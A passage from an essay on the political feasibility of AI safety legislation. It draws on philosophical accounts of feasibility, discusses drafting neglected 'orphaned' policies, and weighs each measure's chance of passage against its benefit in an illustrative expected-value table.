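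Opponents of a bill have a reason to encourage pessimism about its feasibility. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and warns that demanding too much evidence could delay AI regulation too. The paper does not study claims about feasibility, but the same tactic would work with them. A lobbyist who can't persuade a legislator that audits are harmful may still persuade them that an audit bill is a waste of time.

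The objection that forecasts can be self-fulfilling applies much better to potential supporters than to committed opponents. Ten organisations might change their plans because of a forecast, but supporters' confidence would not persuade Trump to sign a bill he dislikes. An analyst can reduce the problem by giving two estimates, one with a serious campaign and one without. If both are close to zero, the obstacle is probably a determined opponent. If they are far apart, announcing only the lower one does real damage by discouraging potential supporters.

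Analysts can also become too attached to the status quo, because a map of interests shows who holds power today. Leicht, for example, was too pessimistic about computing thresholds after SB 1047 failed. A map drawn in early 2025 would have left out the voters who organised against data centres, since many had not yet heard of the projects they later opposed.

### Unlikely is not the same as infeasible

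When people call a policy feasible, they cannot simply mean that it is likely. In *The feasibility issue*, the philosopher Southwood points out that Australia is almost certain not to invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific nation, but could easily do so. Similarly, Britain's government has the votes to pass a frontier AI law, but it is unlikely to pass one by the end of 2027, mostly because the cabinet is reluctant to try.

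Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, proposes a definition that deals with such cases:

feasibility of an outcome = *P*(outcome | the best available action)

Feasibility in this sense is the probability of the outcome if the person or group in question does whatever would give it the best chance. Their own unwillingness does not count against feasibility, because otherwise people could escape a duty by refusing to perform it, but other people's unwillingness does count. For example, Trump's opposition to a bill makes it less feasible for a campaign group, but Trump could not use his own opposition as an excuse.

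Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish two tests in *Political Feasibility*. A categorical test uses hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, to rule out what nobody can do. A comparative test ranks the remaining options by soft constraints, such as institutions, economic conditions and culture, which only lower the chance of success and can change. A law requiring developers to prove that a model could never cause harm might run into a hard constraint. Trump's veto power is a soft constraint that ends with his term in January 2029.

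Lawford-Smith thinks the comparative test is far more useful in politics, because very few serious proposals are strictly impossible. She notes that people might once have asked whether the abolition of slavery was feasible. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, argues that if a soft constraint blocks an important goal, people may have a duty to weaken it over time. For AI safety, this could mean training auditors or winning over a few Republican senators before there is a bill to vote on.

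Southwood also lists common mistakes. People call a proposal infeasible when they mean that it is unlikely or that they dislike it, or when they are thinking of a different version. For example, someone may dismiss a carbon-neutral economy because it is infeasible *without higher petrol prices*. Similarly, an analyst might dismiss federal audits because Congress won't pass a version that leaves all state laws in place. Confusing dislike with infeasibility could affect any panel that rates desirability and feasibility together, including RAND's, because experts who dislike mandatory standards may also underestimate their chances.

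The purpose of a feasibility claim also matters. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that people can use such claims to predict outcomes, compare options or decide who deserves blame. If a governor calls a bill infeasible and then vetoes it, the prediction is accurate but should not spare the governor any blame.

### Orphaned policies

Some AI safety advocates complain of "orphaned policies", proposals that researchers have published but nobody has turned into a bill or taken to legislators. One example is requiring frontier developers to insure against disasters, which could give insurers a reason to check the developers' safety practices. A legislator would need to know how much cover to require, which harms it should include and what happens if the insurer goes bankrupt, and congressional staff rarely have time to work this out.

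Advocates can leave a policy undrafted because they think it cannot pass, and legislators then do not consider it because there is no draft. Stronger measures are especially vulnerable to this, since they look least likely to pass and often need the most detailed drafting. A feasibility study that covers only existing bills will omit measures that were never drafted.

But advocates also neglect some mild proposals, such as easier visas for AI researchers and more public money for safety research, so fear of strong measures can't explain all of the neglect. A shortage of people who can write bills and talk to legislators probably explains part of it. Drafting a bill takes less work than running a full campaign, so it makes sense to draft some strong measures that have little chance today. If a serious incident suddenly changes what Congress will accept, there may be no time to write the bills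 from scratch.

### The costs of aiming too high or too low

A campaign for a bill that cannot pass uses up staff time, money and the goodwill of legislators who take a political risk to support it. It may also prompt opponents to organise, which makes the next bill harder to pass. A legislator may be willing to fight for only one AI bill in a session, so a hopeless bill can displace one that might have passed.

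A failed bill can still be useful. SB 1047 prepared the way for SB 53, and the attention it received probably helped supporters of later bills. But advocates can say this about almost any defeat. They would be more convincing if they stated in advance what the campaign should achieve if the bill fails, such as a hearing or a new Republican sponsor.

One risk of aiming low is that the measure passes and changes very little. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer subject to its full duties. A weak law can also block a stronger one later, as in the veto player example.

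Gilabert illustrates the choice with workers deciding whether to strike for a 10% or a 20% pay rise. If the smaller rise is much more likely and they are desperately poor, they should probably settle for it, but if they can afford to lose, it makes more sense to try for 20%. For AI safety, the choice depends on how much a modest law would help. Someone who thinks a disclosure law would prevent most disasters should pursue it because it is more likely to pass, while someone who thinks it would prevent almost none has little to lose by pushing for a stronger law.

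### Weighing feasibility against benefit

An analyst can make this choice clearer by separately estimating the chance that a measure becomes law and the benefit if it does, then multiplying the two. In the table, the chances are the earlier estimates for federal law by January 2029, with 2% for a ban. The benefits are invented, on a scale where 100 means removing all the risk.

| Measure | Chance | Benefit if adopted | Expected benefit |
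|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reporting | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| Independent audits | 30% | 15 | 4.5 |
| Approval before release | 10% | 50 | 5.0 |
| Ban on development | 2% | 90 | 1.8 |

Judging by feasibility alone would favour frameworks and reporting, while judging by benefit alone would favour the ban. Multiplying feasibility by benefit puts approval slightly ahead of audits, even though approval is only a third as likely to pass. That lead is fragile, because if approval's chance of passing were 8% instead of 10%, its expected benefit would fall to 4.0.

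Estimating a policy's chance of passing separately from its benefit also helps people see where they disagree. One expert may think audits would work but cannot pass, while another may think they would pass but achieve nothing. Both might call audits "unpromising", but the first could change their mind after a vote count, and the second only after seeing what auditors find. The benefit estimates are usually less certain. If approval has a 10% chance of passing and its benefit could be anything from 10 to 80, its expected benefit ranges from 1 to 8, and a more precise estimate of its chances would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

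A campaign group should also ask how much difference its own work would make. Suppose the same budget would raise the chance of audits from 30% to 36%, or the chance of approval from 10% to 11%. Campaigning for audits would add 0.9 (0.06 × 15) to the expected benefit, while campaigning for approval would add 0.5 (0.01 × 50). The group should choose audits even though approval has the higher total expected benefit.

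Finally, passing one law can change the chances of passing another. If a federal law on frameworks and reporting cut the chance of approval from 10% to 5%, it would subtract 2.5 points of expected benefit, half of what the law itself was worth. If it gave a regulator the experience and public trust to ask for more, and raised the chance of approval to 15%, it would add 2.5 points. The disclosure law would be worth three times as much in the second case as in the first.
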